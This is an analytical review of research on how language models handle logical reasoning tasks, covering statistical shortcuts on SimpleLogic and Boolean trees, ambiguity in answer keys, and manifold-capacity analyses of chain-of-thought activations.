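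People also withdraw conclusions when they learn something new. If you know that Ann's train leaves at nine, you might conclude that she will be in London by noon. When you then hear that the drivers are on strike, you give up that conclusion without deciding that the timetable was wrong. This can't happen in Boolean logic, where a conclusion follows if it is true under every assignment that makes the premises true. Adding a premise can only remove assignments from that set, so everything that followed before still follows.

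### Why a model may do worse in prose

Suppose a model accepts the 30-year-old with a job, but the answer key uses (E or S) and O, so it rejects her. There are three possible explanations:

- The model misread the rule, for example by overlooking the age limit.
- It read the rule as (E or S) and O, but made a mistake in working out the answer.
- It read the rule as E or (S and O) and worked that out correctly, so its answer is defensible and the key is open to dispute.

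Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is using a different reading or making mistakes. On the eight cases in the table, a model that always applies the other reading without error scores 75%, and so does a model that uses the answer key's reading but gets two cases wrong.

Researchers can measure misreading by having a model translate the prose into a formal language and leaving the inference to a program. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) tested seven models and four formal languages this way. Averaged over two sets of generated problems, accuracy ranged from 46% with a rule-based language called Pyke to 65% with first-order logic. The program doesn't make errors of inference, so these failures must come from the translation, though some were only errors of syntax. *LOGICPO* (2025) gives examples of misreadings. Two fine-tuned models confused the logic of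 "neither ... nor". Models also often gave the same property different names in successive sentences, which stops the program from connecting them.

Reasoning models may have largely overcome this problem for simple sentences. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested translation separately from judging which conclusions follow. OpenAI's o3 translated 95.3% of sentences correctly and judged 98.8% of arguments correctly. The paper also tested a version of each problem in nonsense words, where "a human chased a donkey" became "a borogove snicker-snacked a tove". Across all the models, accuracy on arguments was 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense, so familiar words made almost no difference on these problems. But a program generated the sentences from a small set of patterns, which makes them much easier to translate than ordinary writing.

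Models usually do better with symbols than with prose when the two are compared directly. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the same satisfiability formulas in mathematical notation, in a compact machine format and as two kinds of story about friends and cookies. Every model scored highest with mathematical notation and the stories generally produced the lowest scores, although o3-mini's scores were fairly stable across formats. Part of the loss probably comes from unfamiliar notation rather than from English, because on one task DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored 9 and 10 percentage points lower in the machine format, which contains no story, than in mathematical notation.

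The stories also create a problem with the key. In one story, Alice will be happy if she gets any of three cookies. Under the formula, she is happy only if she gets one of them, but the sentence alone doesn't rule out that something else would also make her happy.

Models look more consistent when both versions are formal. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) converted satisfiability formulas into equivalent problems about graphs and packing boxes. Most models gave the same answer to both versions more than 80% of the time. But many models tended to call every formula satisfiable, and a model that gives the same answer to every problem will score perfectly on this measure of consistency.

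The result is less reassuring when both versions of a problem are in prose. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote rules in logically equivalent ways, for example by adding double negatives or turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q". Between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers changed, depending on the model, which was about 20 percentage points more than when the researchers reran the original problems. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, none of which is among the strongest models now.

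Rewriting "if p then q" as "not p, or q" assumes the material conditional, so a critic could say the answer key is at fault. This is probably a minor objection for these problems, because the prompt also supplies facts, and given p, both sentences imply q. An exclusive reading of "or" would be a bigger problem. Given not-p, q is undetermined under the answer key, but someone who reads "or" as exclusive would conclude that q is false.

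Hasan and colleagues found a clearer case of a disputable answer key. Models averaged 52.3% when the question was worded "Is it incorrect that ...?" or used "invalid" in the same way. With "not correct" and "not valid" instead, the average was 33.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. The key treats the two wordings as equivalent, but in conversation, someone who thinks Ashwin might come would usually answer yes to "Is it not correct that Ashwin might come?" As Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, the phrase is ambiguous, so some of the answers marked wrong probably reflect normal English usage.

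Inference errors are easiest to identify when nothing needs to be interpreted. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple formal language. The proofs often contained steps that the same models rejected as invalid when shown them in isolation. Ambiguous wording or a disputed answer key cannot explain this inconsistency.

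### Why leave these things out?

Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that abstract problems are better tests of reasoning because they have no subject matter, which leaves less room for remembered knowledge. They give the example of asking whether two colours are enough to colour a graph so that no linked points match. A model that remembers a theorem about cycles of odd length can answer without reasoning its way to the result. Abstract problems also separate models that score similarly on other tests. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87% and 92% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics questions, but 35%, 49% and 94% respectively on one of the proof-writing tasks.

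This is a good defence of the tasks as tests of inference. It matters even more for research on mechanisms, because the eligibility rule has no single correct label for a linear probe when E is true and O is false.

But improving a model's skill at one part of a reasoning task may not improve its performance on the whole task. Rabern and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 100,000 translations from sentences to formulas. Its accuracy at translating rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, but its accuracy at judging arguments rose only from 36.7% to 39.7%. The training included no examples of judging arguments, so the model was not trained to combine the two skills.

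Researchers can also restore some of the missing features and still know the correct answers. The tax laws of Choi and colleagues have a computable answer under each bracketing, and Andrieu and Sileo's problems include the rule that determines how to read them. Formal languages such as answer set programming, one of the four that Beiser and colleagues tested, can represent conclusions that new facts can overturn. A generator built on such a language could produce problems about late trains and wet matches and record the correct conclusion before and after each new fact.

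## Can a model solve the synthetic task without learning the logic?

One rule for answering questions about Boolean trees ignores the leaves and uses only the top operator: True for OR, False for AND, and a guess for XOR.

To work out how well this does, suppose the generator makes each leaf True or False with equal probability. It also picks each operator independently, with AND, OR and XOR equally likely. Let p be the probability that an input to a node is True. The node itself is then True with probability

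- p² for AND
- 2p − p² for OR
- 2p − 2p² for XOR

The average of the three is (4p − 2p²)/3, which equals 1/2 when p = 1/2. The leaves start at 1/2, so every node above them also has a 1/2 chance of being True. Like a probe that reads only a node's operator, the rule is therefore right three times in four on OR and AND and half the time on XOR, which gives

(3/4 + 3/4 + 1/2) / 3 = 2/3

whatever the height of the tree.

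Researchers often balance the final answers, as Chun and colleagues did with 128 True trees and 128 False ones, but this doesn't change the rule's accuracy. Among the True trees, half have OR at the top, a third have XOR and a sixth have AND. The rule gets all the ORs and half the XORs right, for a score of 2/3. The same holds for the False trees with AND and OR swapped, so the rule scores 2/3 on any mix of True and False trees.

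The figure depends on the other assumptions. The rule would score 75% without XOR and 50% with only XOR. Balancing the answers for each top operator also lowers the score to 50%, but then the operators one level down help predict the answer. For example, a tree with AND at the top needs two True inputs to be True, so in True trees those inputs are more likely than usual to be ORs. A rule that uses the top three operators would score 63% on this more carefully balanced set.

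Accuracy above 50% is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Ministral scored 59% on height-5 trees without chain of thought, which is lower than the top-operator rule would score under these assumptions.

### SimpleLogic

Trained models pick up shortcuts of this kind even when a correct method is within their reach. The founding result comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a set of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists some facts about Alice and some rules, and asks whether another fact follows. In one, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. She is, because the rules include "if shiny, then tame", "if tame, then friendly" and "if friendly, then dull". The difficulty is finding these three rules among more than 60.

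Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules. Each rule has one to three conditions, all of which must hold. There is no "or" and no "not". The longest chains have six steps.

The researchers used BERT, a 12-layer pretrained language model from 2018. They first proved that BERT can represent a correct algorithm, by setting its parameters by hand so that it carries out forward chaining. This method starts with the facts, applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats. In the hand-built network:

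1. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with slots for three conditions and a conclusion. Dummy conditions that are always true fill any empty slots.
2. In each later layer, attention heads check every condition against what the network has proved so far. A proved condition gets a value of at least 0.8, and an unproved one gets at most 0.2.
3. The MLP adds the three values. Three proved conditions give at least 2.4, while a single unproved one keeps the sum at or below 2.2, so the MLP can tell the two cases apart and mark the conclusion as proved.

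Each layer after the first performs one round, and the network solved every problem of up to ten steps.

The next question was whether BERT would learn such an algorithm from examples. Sampling uniformly from all possible problems would be little use, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

- **Rule-priority:** choose the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fill in the facts and rules at random, and then compute the answer.
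- **Label-priority:** decide at random which adjectives are true of Alice, and then choose facts and rules that agree with this.

Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method and set some aside for testing. The table gives BERT's accuracy by the number of steps required. LP* is a slightly altered version of the label-priority method, and its problems tend to allow more alternative proofs of the same answer.

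| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
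| Both | LP* | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Forward chaining works equally well on all of these problems, so a network that had learned it would have scored close to 100% in every row. Long chains can't fully explain the failures, because the model trained on label-priority problems did better on six-step rule-priority problems than on two-step ones.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Among rule-priority problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules have the answer True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. An extra rule can make a new conclusion provable but can never make an old one unprovable, so more rules will usually mean more True answers, however the problems are sampled. Adding facts has the same effect. Lengthening the rules has the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one.

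To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a shortcut, researchers built a rule-priority set with equal numbers of True and False answers at each rule count up to 80. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this set, so it had been using the rule count. A model trained on the balanced set also did better on six-step label-priority problems, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3%. That is still poor, and other shortcuts presumably account for many of the remaining errors.

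Removing all of these correlations between features and answers by the same method soon becomes impractical. If a fraction q of the problems with some feature have the rarer answer, a researcher has to generate about 0.5/q times as many problems and discard the surplus to end up with the original number, half with each answer. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are True, and the factor is 5.5. If the rules also have a certain average length, 97.5% are True and the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are True and the factor is 55.6. Each of these factors applies to only one combination of values. Even balancing the rule count alone, up to 80, meant generating 5.6 million problems.

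This calculation assumes the researcher samples problems at random and discards some. A generator that builds problems with a specified answer and specified features could be much more efficient, but it would remove only the features its designer had thought of, and a neural network can find others.

### Do larger models have the same weakness?

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) gave newer models SimpleLogic problems of up to 11 steps, once with ordinary adjectives and once with random strings such as "a#d}". GPT-5 scored 100% on both versions, of 3,600 problems each. A statistical shortcut is very unlikely to achieve this, because features like the number of rules almost never fully determine the answer. But GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so the result doesn't show that it could score as well in a single pass.

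Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with adjectives but only 65% with random strings. It may have had trouble reading the strings, but forward chaining works the same way with any symbols. GPT-4.1's score of 64% with adjectives is weak evidence of partial success, because the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 65% while often giving the same answer regardless of the problem.

Satisfiability problems allow a direct check for this sort of bias, because a model that calls a formula satisfiable can be asked for values that satisfy it. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested seven public models of 14 to 120 billion parameters this way. Llama-3.3-70B called 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. On one family of satisfiable formulas with 20 brackets, its verdict was right 96.7% of the time, but none of the assignments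 it gave worked. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the right verdict on every 50-bracket formula in the same family, but a valid assignment for only 8.3%.

In some of these cases, the model may have reasoned soundly and then made a slip in a long list of values. That can hardly explain Llama's results, because it also often answered "satisfiable" for unsatisfiable formulas. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that the problem extended to the strongest reasoning models of mid-2025 and lists statistical shortcuts among the causes of their errors. Those models could solve well-known puzzles but tended to fail on trivially easy altered versions.

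### A shortcut in multi-step arithmetic

Accuracy tests like these can reveal that a network takes a shortcut without showing what it computes. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined such tests with activation patching. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, what is c?", which it had to answer without writing out the steps. All arithmetic was modulo 23. The training problems had one to five steps, with 25,000 templates for each length from two to five. They removed test problems whose earlier steps overlapped with the training set, so the model couldn't recall intermediate results from training.

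When the steps always appeared in the order they are calculated, the model scored 100% on new problems of up to five steps. It also scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones, although its training included no problems of those lengths.

Patching suggested that this model worked step by step. When the counterfactual problem had a different first number, the influential activations were at the end of the first step in the early layers and at the ends of successively later steps in deeper layers. When the researchers instead changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the second result the same, the effect of patching faded after the second step, as expected if the model passes on only the result. In another test, they blocked each token from attending to anything before the current step, and the model could no longer solve the problems at all. Its accuracy recovered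 quickly once tokens could also attend to the previous step.

When the researchers shuffled the order of the steps in training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, and the errors followed a pattern. In the example above, c is 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, so a model can add up the numbers with the signs in front of them and ignore the variables. This shortcut works in any order, but it fails if the second step is b=3−a, because subtracting a reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2.

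On five-step problems presented in forward order, the model trained on shuffled steps scored 92% when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 4% when two did, which is about what random guessing would score. A quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so nearly a third of five-step problems contain no such step, and the shortcut can solve those.

Lin and colleagues switched to a larger, pretrained GPT-2 for patching because the model trained from scratch made too many errors. On three-step problems where no variable was subtracted, only activations at the numbers and the output mattered. When a step subtracted a variable, the activation at that variable mattered too. This fits the shortcut well, although it only shows where the information was, not how the model combined it.

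More training may also move a model past the shortcut. With ten times as many five-step templates, the pretrained GPT-2 scored 92% on forward-order problems in which three of the four later steps subtracted a variable, which adding up signed numbers can't explain. But it scored only 47% when all four subtracted a variable.

Large models from 2024 showed a similar pattern when the researchers told them to answer immediately. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from none to two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. Rewriting the problems as sentences about apples made little difference, with GPT-4o falling from 94% to 28% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 98% to 35%. These tests measured only answers, so they suggest that the large models have the same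 weakness but don't show that the mechanism is the same.

The model trained on ordered steps is the more worrying case for interpretability research. Its step-by-step mechanism passed several causal tests and worked on longer problems. But Lin and colleagues point out that it never had to track variable names, because the variable in each step always came from the step before. A researcher who had used only ordered data would have described that network correctly, but the description would have been a poor guide to a model trained on ordinary text, where premises come in any order.

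### Several explanations for one network

Even when a network computes the right function on every input, researchers may be unable to tell which algorithm it uses. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both A and B" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods produce different intermediate values, so a network that computes XOR should in principle contain one set or the other.

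Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria can settle such questions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit by deleting everything else and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

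They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each placement with a form of activation patching. If a group of neurons stands for "A or B", replacing its activity with that from another input should change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 placements that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

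The counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate, incompatible explanation. But in one tiny network, two different algorithms got perfect scores on a causal test, so patching alone wasn't enough to choose between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. None of these networks was a transformer. A language model is vastly larger but also uses its components for many tasks, so the two effects oppose each other, and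 nobody yet knows which is stronger.

It is reasonable for an engineer working on a single network to accept an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if the explanation isn't unique. Uniqueness matters more for transfer, where the claim is that two models use the same mechanism. If thousands of explanations fit each model, a researcher could find a match between models that work differently, or miss one between models that work alike.

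Researchers can't list every circuit in a pretrained transformer, but they can repeat a search for circuits and see whether the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on simple language tasks such as subject-verb agreement. They resampled the prompts 100 times, paraphrased them and varied the search settings. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits.

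A published mechanism may therefore be a product of how the researchers sampled their problems or analysed the network. In either case there is nothing to transfer, so failing to find the mechanism in prose or in a larger model is not evidence about the effects of prose or model size.

### How researchers can guard against this

The easiest precaution is to calculate a shortcut's accuracy and report it beside the model's. For Boolean trees, researchers can also test the model on trees where the top-operator rule is always wrong, which are False trees with OR at the top and True trees with AND at the top. These make up a sixth of a random sample. A model that evaluates the tree should be as accurate on them as on other trees.

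Pairs of problems can also test whether a model reads only the operators. If two trees have the same operators but differ in one leaf and in their answers, any fixed rule that reads only the operators must get one of them wrong. Chen and colleagues' patching study used only pairs that the model got right, so such a rule can't explain the model's answers on those pairs.

Testing on several sampling schemes would have shown at once that BERT had not learned the logic, but the LP* result shows that passing on two schemes is not enough. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. A model performs perfectly under every possible sampling scheme only if it is right on every input, and good average accuracy on a few schemes doesn't guarantee that. Researchers can check every input when the trees are small, since there are only 559,872 inputs even at height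 3. For taller trees, they have to choose which structures to hold out of training, and that choice affects what the test can detect. Lin and colleagues' ordered model passed a test on longer problems, but such a test could not reveal that the model depended on the order of the steps. Es-sebbani and colleagues varied structure and presentation separately, and found that just shuffling the brackets of a formula changed accuracy in every family they tested.

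Interventions can then test the proposed mechanism. The most informative ones change the inputs while holding an intermediate value fixed, as Lin and colleagues did. If the model relies on that value, its later computation should not change. For circuits, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the results overlap. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method that formally guarantees a circuit will stay the same when the set of examples changes slightly. Stability is necessary, but resampling from one generator can't reveal a bias in that generator. If every tree in the pool comes from the same program, a circuit that uses only the top operator could still be perfectly stable.

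## Do the dynamics found on Boolean trees also appear on prose?

Chun and colleagues have released two versions of their study, and the later one takes up a question the original left open. The original, dated 23 February 2026, used only Boolean trees and one model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning. A node's truth value became easy to separate in the model's activations just before the model wrote it, and much harder soon afterwards. They called this brief rise and fall a geometric pulse. The value became easy to separate again when a later step needed it. They noted that they hadn't tested ambiguous language, less structured subjects, or models with 70 billion or more parameters, whose residual streams are wider.

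The revision, from later in 2026, adds a task in which the model reads a prose description of an applicant and decides whether they are eligible. It also adds three models, with about 7, 14 and 20 billion parameters. The pulse appeared in every reported combination of task and model. Whether this amounts to transfer depends on what the researchers measured and on how much of the Boolean set-up the new task keeps.

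### How manifold capacity works

Each token's vector in Ministral's residual stream has 4,096 numbers. Suppose a researcher collects 256 of these vectors, one per tree, just before the model writes the value of node 5. Can a plane separate the vectors from trees where node 5 is True from those where it is False?

A plane can almost certainly separate the 256 trees by label, but the researcher learns nothing from this. The plane has 4,096 adjustable weights, and the labelled trees impose only 256 conditions on them. Unless some of the trees' vectors are combinations of others, some choice of weights will meet all the conditions for any labelling, even a random one.

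Testing a linear probe on trees outside its training set avoids this problem. Manifold capacity instead measures how many dimensions a researcher can discard at random before the separation fails. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) developed the theory for perception in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*. There, a manifold is the set of responses to one object under varying conditions, such as a dog seen from every angle. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* applied the theory to artificial networks. A Boolean node has two manifolds, the vectors from trees where it is True and the vectors from trees where it is False.

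The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply each vector by +1 if the node is True and by −1 if it is False. A plane through the origin separates the two groups exactly when all of these signed vectors lie on the same side of it.
2. Form the cone of the signed vectors, which contains every sum of them with weights of zero or more.
3. Draw a random vector t, with each component from a standard normal distribution. Find the point in the cone closest to t, which is the projection of t onto the cone, and square its length. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes how to do this with a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.
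4. Repeat this with many random vectors and take the average, which is N*.

In symbols,

N* = E[ ‖projection of t onto the cone‖² ]

capacity = 2 / N*

where E means the average over random vectors and 2 is the number of groups.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes N* as roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which the groups stay separable at least half the time after a random projection. This description rests on a theorem from *Living on the edge* (2013), which defines a cone's "statistical dimension" using the same average squared length. Two randomly oriented cones will probably share a direction if their statistical dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space, and probably won't if the total is smaller.

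The weight vectors that separate True from False form a cone too, and its statistical dimension is 4,096 − N*. Projecting the data onto k random dimensions restricts the weights to a random k-dimensional subspace, whose statistical dimension is k. A separating plane therefore probably still exists if k + 4,096 − N* exceeds 4,096, that is, if k exceeds N*.

Two extreme cases with 256 trees show the scale of the measure:

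- **All signed vectors point in one direction.** Every True vector points one way and every False vector points the opposite way, so the cone is a single ray. Half the time, a random vector points away from the ray, and the closest point is the origin, with length zero. Otherwise its component along the ray counts, and the square of that component averages 1. So N* = 1/2 and the capacity is 4.
- **All signed vectors are at right angles to each other.** Each of the 256 directions contributes 1/2 in the same way. So N* = 128 and the capacity is 2/128, or about 0.016.

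Coin-flip labels typically give a capacity close to 0.016 as well. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that 256 points in general position in 128 dimensions are separable for exactly half of all possible labellings. Random labels are therefore perfectly separable in Ministral's 4,096 dimensions, even though their capacity is very low.

A linear probe could score 100% on two representations whose capacities differ twelvefold. A node in the bottom row has 12 possible combinations of operator and leaves. If the model only stored each combination in its own direction, at right angles to the others, N* would be 6 and the capacity 1/3. If it had worked out the answer and kept only a single direction for True or False, the capacity would be 4.

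### The pulse on Boolean trees

Chun and colleagues used a fixed output format in which each node has a numbered header, a line that begins "Logic:" and a line that begins "Result:". These markers serve as shared reference points across the 256 answers, called temporal anchors. The 31 nodes provide 93 anchors, and at each one the researchers could calculate the capacity of any node, including nodes the model had already solved or not yet reached.

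In a height-5 tree, the model solves the 16 nodes of the bottom row first. Node 5 is a typical node in that row, and its parent, node 19, combines it with node 6. At layer 20, the capacity of a node like this peaks when the model solves it, then falls back to its baseline, and peaks again when the model reaches the parent. For node 5, the model solves 13 other nodes between the two peaks. Trees of height 4 gave the same pattern.

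Capacity begins to rise in layers 13 to 15, at the header and the "Logic:" marker. At the "Result:" marker, just before the answer, it rises strongly in all layers. After the model moves on to the next node, capacity stays raised for a while in the early layers, probably because the word "True" or "False" is in the recent text. Capacity drops quickly in layers 13 to 15, and in the later layers the old value is no longer easy to separate.

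Part of this pattern would appear in any model that gets the answers right. Chou and colleagues point out that the last step of a transformer, from vector to logits, is linear, so the model gives "True" a higher logit than "False" whenever its final vector lies on one side of a fixed plane. Ministral got all 31 nodes right in 251 of the 256 trees, so its final vectors at the "Result:" marker had to fall on the correct side of that plane almost every time. Chun and colleagues found that all nodes separate along the same direction at that marker. The rise at the earlier markers and the second peak are more informative, because the model isn't about to write that node's result at those points.

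The second peak might still have a trivial cause. When the model reaches a parent node, it normally writes out the expression it is about to evaluate, so it may be preparing to write the children's values. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They told the model to name the children without giving their values, as in "[05] and [06]". The children's capacity still peaked at the parent, with no statistically significant difference from the normal format.
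- They replaced the whole expression with 15 asterisks, the same number of tokens. The line now contained no names, values or operator, and the children's capacity still rose.

With the asterisks, the model was less accurate on nodes near the top of the tree, and capacity was lower there too. This is the study's best evidence that the second peak comes from the calculation rather than the wording. The model could still look up the child nodes' results, which were visible earlier in the text.

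Attention is the obvious way to do so. For each parent and child, the researchers took the strongest attention at layer 20 from the parent's "Logic:" line back to the child's result. Among direct children, this score had a correlation of 0.723 with the child's capacity at the end of the parent's line, accounting for about half the variance. The revision suggests that the model attends more to values that are still separable. But the researchers measured capacity at the parent's line, where attention delivers the information, so it is at least as plausible that attention causes the rise. Blocking that attention, as Lin and colleagues did in their arithmetic study, would help show which explanation is right.

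Chun and colleagues also compared the directions along which True and False separate. At the moment of reuse, all left-hand children shared one direction and all right-hand children shared another, wherever they were in the tree. They conclude that the model applies the same local rule throughout. This is reasonable, because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a shared direction is unlikely to be chance.

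For the same reason, their other finding about directions is weaker. A node's direction when the model solves it is mostly perpendicular to its direction when the model reuses it. The researchers take this as a sign that the model rotates finished values out of its workspace, but two noisy estimates, each from 256 examples, could be nearly perpendicular without any rotation.

### Retention and readiness

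The accuracy of linear probes on the same activations also peaked when the model solved a node, but it stayed above 90% in the later layers for up to two more nodes, even though capacity had already fallen. Results were similar for logistic regression and for a support vector machine, which looks for the plane with the widest gap between the two groups.

Chun and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing retention from readiness. High probe accuracy means the model has retained the value somewhere in its activations, while high capacity means the value is ready for a simple linear step to use. They propose that the model manages the residual stream's limited bandwidth by expanding each value when it is needed and compressing it afterwards, a process they call Dynamic Manifold Management.

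The two measurements do differ, but capacity is not enough to establish "readiness". *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) contrasts the support vector machine, which measures separability in the best case, with capacity, which measures it in the average case over random projections. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* similarly treats capacity as a measure of how many randomly chosen neurons a decoder needs, rather than how well the best decoder could do with all of them.

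Training sets the weights of a transformer's later layers, so unlike random readouts, these layers may pick out exactly the direction in which an old value lies. A value with low capacity could therefore still be available to the components that use it. Conversely, the model may not use a value with high capacity, just as it may not use a value that a probe can recover.

The bandwidth explanation is also open to doubt for these trees. Giving each of the 31 node values its own direction would take up 31 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. The stream has much else to carry, but limited space doesn't obviously force the model to compress anything. A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't need node 5's value while it works on node 12, so no attention head copies that value into the vectors at those tokens.

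Chun and colleagues also argue, in the original version, that the timing of the pulse supports the view that chain of thought drives the answer rather than justifying it afterward. The timing isn't enough to show this, because a model that had already computed the final answer would still need each node's value to write that value down. Ministral's drop from 99.2% to 59% without the written steps is better evidence that it needed those steps.

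### The eligibility task

Each problem in the new task describes an applicant in a few sentences and gives four criteria, two groups and a final rule. Amounts of money are in dollars. The prompt for one version includes a worked example about a woman named Maria Chen.

| Item | Rule | Maria Chen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | age ≥ 27 | 29 | met |
| C2 | income ≥ 70,000 | 74,000 | met |
| G1 | C1 AND C2 | | met |
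| C3 | credit score ≥ 720 | 710 | not met |
| C4 | savings ≥ 15,000 | 18,500 | met |
| G2 | C3 OR C4 | | met |
| Final | G1 AND G2 | | eligible |

The description also mentions where she lives, how long she has been at her firm, her degree and her lack of dependants, none of which matters. Thresholds and operators vary from one problem to the next. For another applicant, Brian Hawkins, G2 requires both C3 and C4, and the final rule requires only one of the two groups. The wording and order also vary a little. Chen has "liquid savings", listed after her credit score, while Hawkins has "readily accessible savings", listed before his.

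The arrangement of the tree never changes, and the model always works through it in the order of the table. Chun and colleagues ran three versions:

- **Standard:** the model uses the same sort of template as for the Boolean trees.
- **Silenced:** the "Logic:" lines for G1, G2 and the final rule are masked, so the model can't mention the earlier results there.
- **Free text:** the model writes an ordinary sentence for each item, but still begins each line with its label, such as "C1:" or "G1:".

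Free text has no fixed "Logic:" and "Result:" markers, so the researchers measured capacity at the ends of words within each labelled line. This makes the timing less precise, because the fifth word may come before the comparison in one answer and after it in another.

The table gives accuracy for all the runs in the revision, with 256 problems in each.

| Task | Model | Version | Final answer correct | Every step correct |
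|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Ministral 3 8B | Standard | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Boolean | Qwen2.5-14B | Strict format | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| Boolean | gpt-oss-20b | Strict format | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Eligibility | Ministral 3 8B | Standard | 100% | 100% |
| Eligibility | Ministral 3 8B | Silenced | 100% | 100% |
| Eligibility | Ministral 3 8B | Free text | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| Eligibility | Qwen2.5-7B | Free text | 64.8% | 43.4% |

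The researchers report the same qualitative pattern in every row, with one peak when the model solves an item and another when it reuses the item. In the silenced version, the capacity of C1 to C4 and of the two groups still rose when the model evaluated the rule that depended on them. The two new models tested on the Boolean task had different training from Ministral, and Qwen2.5-14B is not a specialised reasoning model. So the pulse also occurs in models other than Ministral and without the words "True" and "False".

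The lower scores limit what some of the rows can show. On a quarter of the trees, gpt-oss-20b broke the required format, which supplies the temporal anchors. Qwen2.5-7B reached the right verdict for 166 applicants but got every line right for only 111, so at least 55 of its correct verdicts followed at least one wrong step. A pulse in the average over all 256 answers therefore does not guarantee that a particular answer came from sound reasoning.

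Chun and colleagues suggest in the original version that their work could help detect truthful reasoning. To support that, they would have to show that the pulse differs between sound and unsound answers to the same kind of problem. The correlation they found between a node's capacity and its accuracy doesn't show this, because the labels are the correct values. When a model computes the wrong value, its vector tends to fall on the wrong side, and capacity drops even if the model followed the same process.

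Ministral's free-text answers show how hard it is to judge a step from its wording. The model concluded that Hawkins was eligible because both groups were met. Both were met, but his final rule required only one, and the model would have reached the same answer if it had misread OR as AND.

### How much of this is transfer to prose?

Only the description of the applicant is in prose. The rules still consist of inequalities, labels and the operators AND and OR, so they have none of the ambiguities of ordinary language.

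The new material is therefore in the first kind of step, where the model finds a number in a sentence and compares it with a threshold. This is a real addition, because the model has to ignore the applicant's city and degree and handle some variation in wording and order. After it writes "met" or "not met" for the four criteria, it only has to evaluate a Boolean tree of height 2, with three operators instead of the original 31. A pulse at G1, G2 and the final rule nearly repeats the original finding on a smaller tree.

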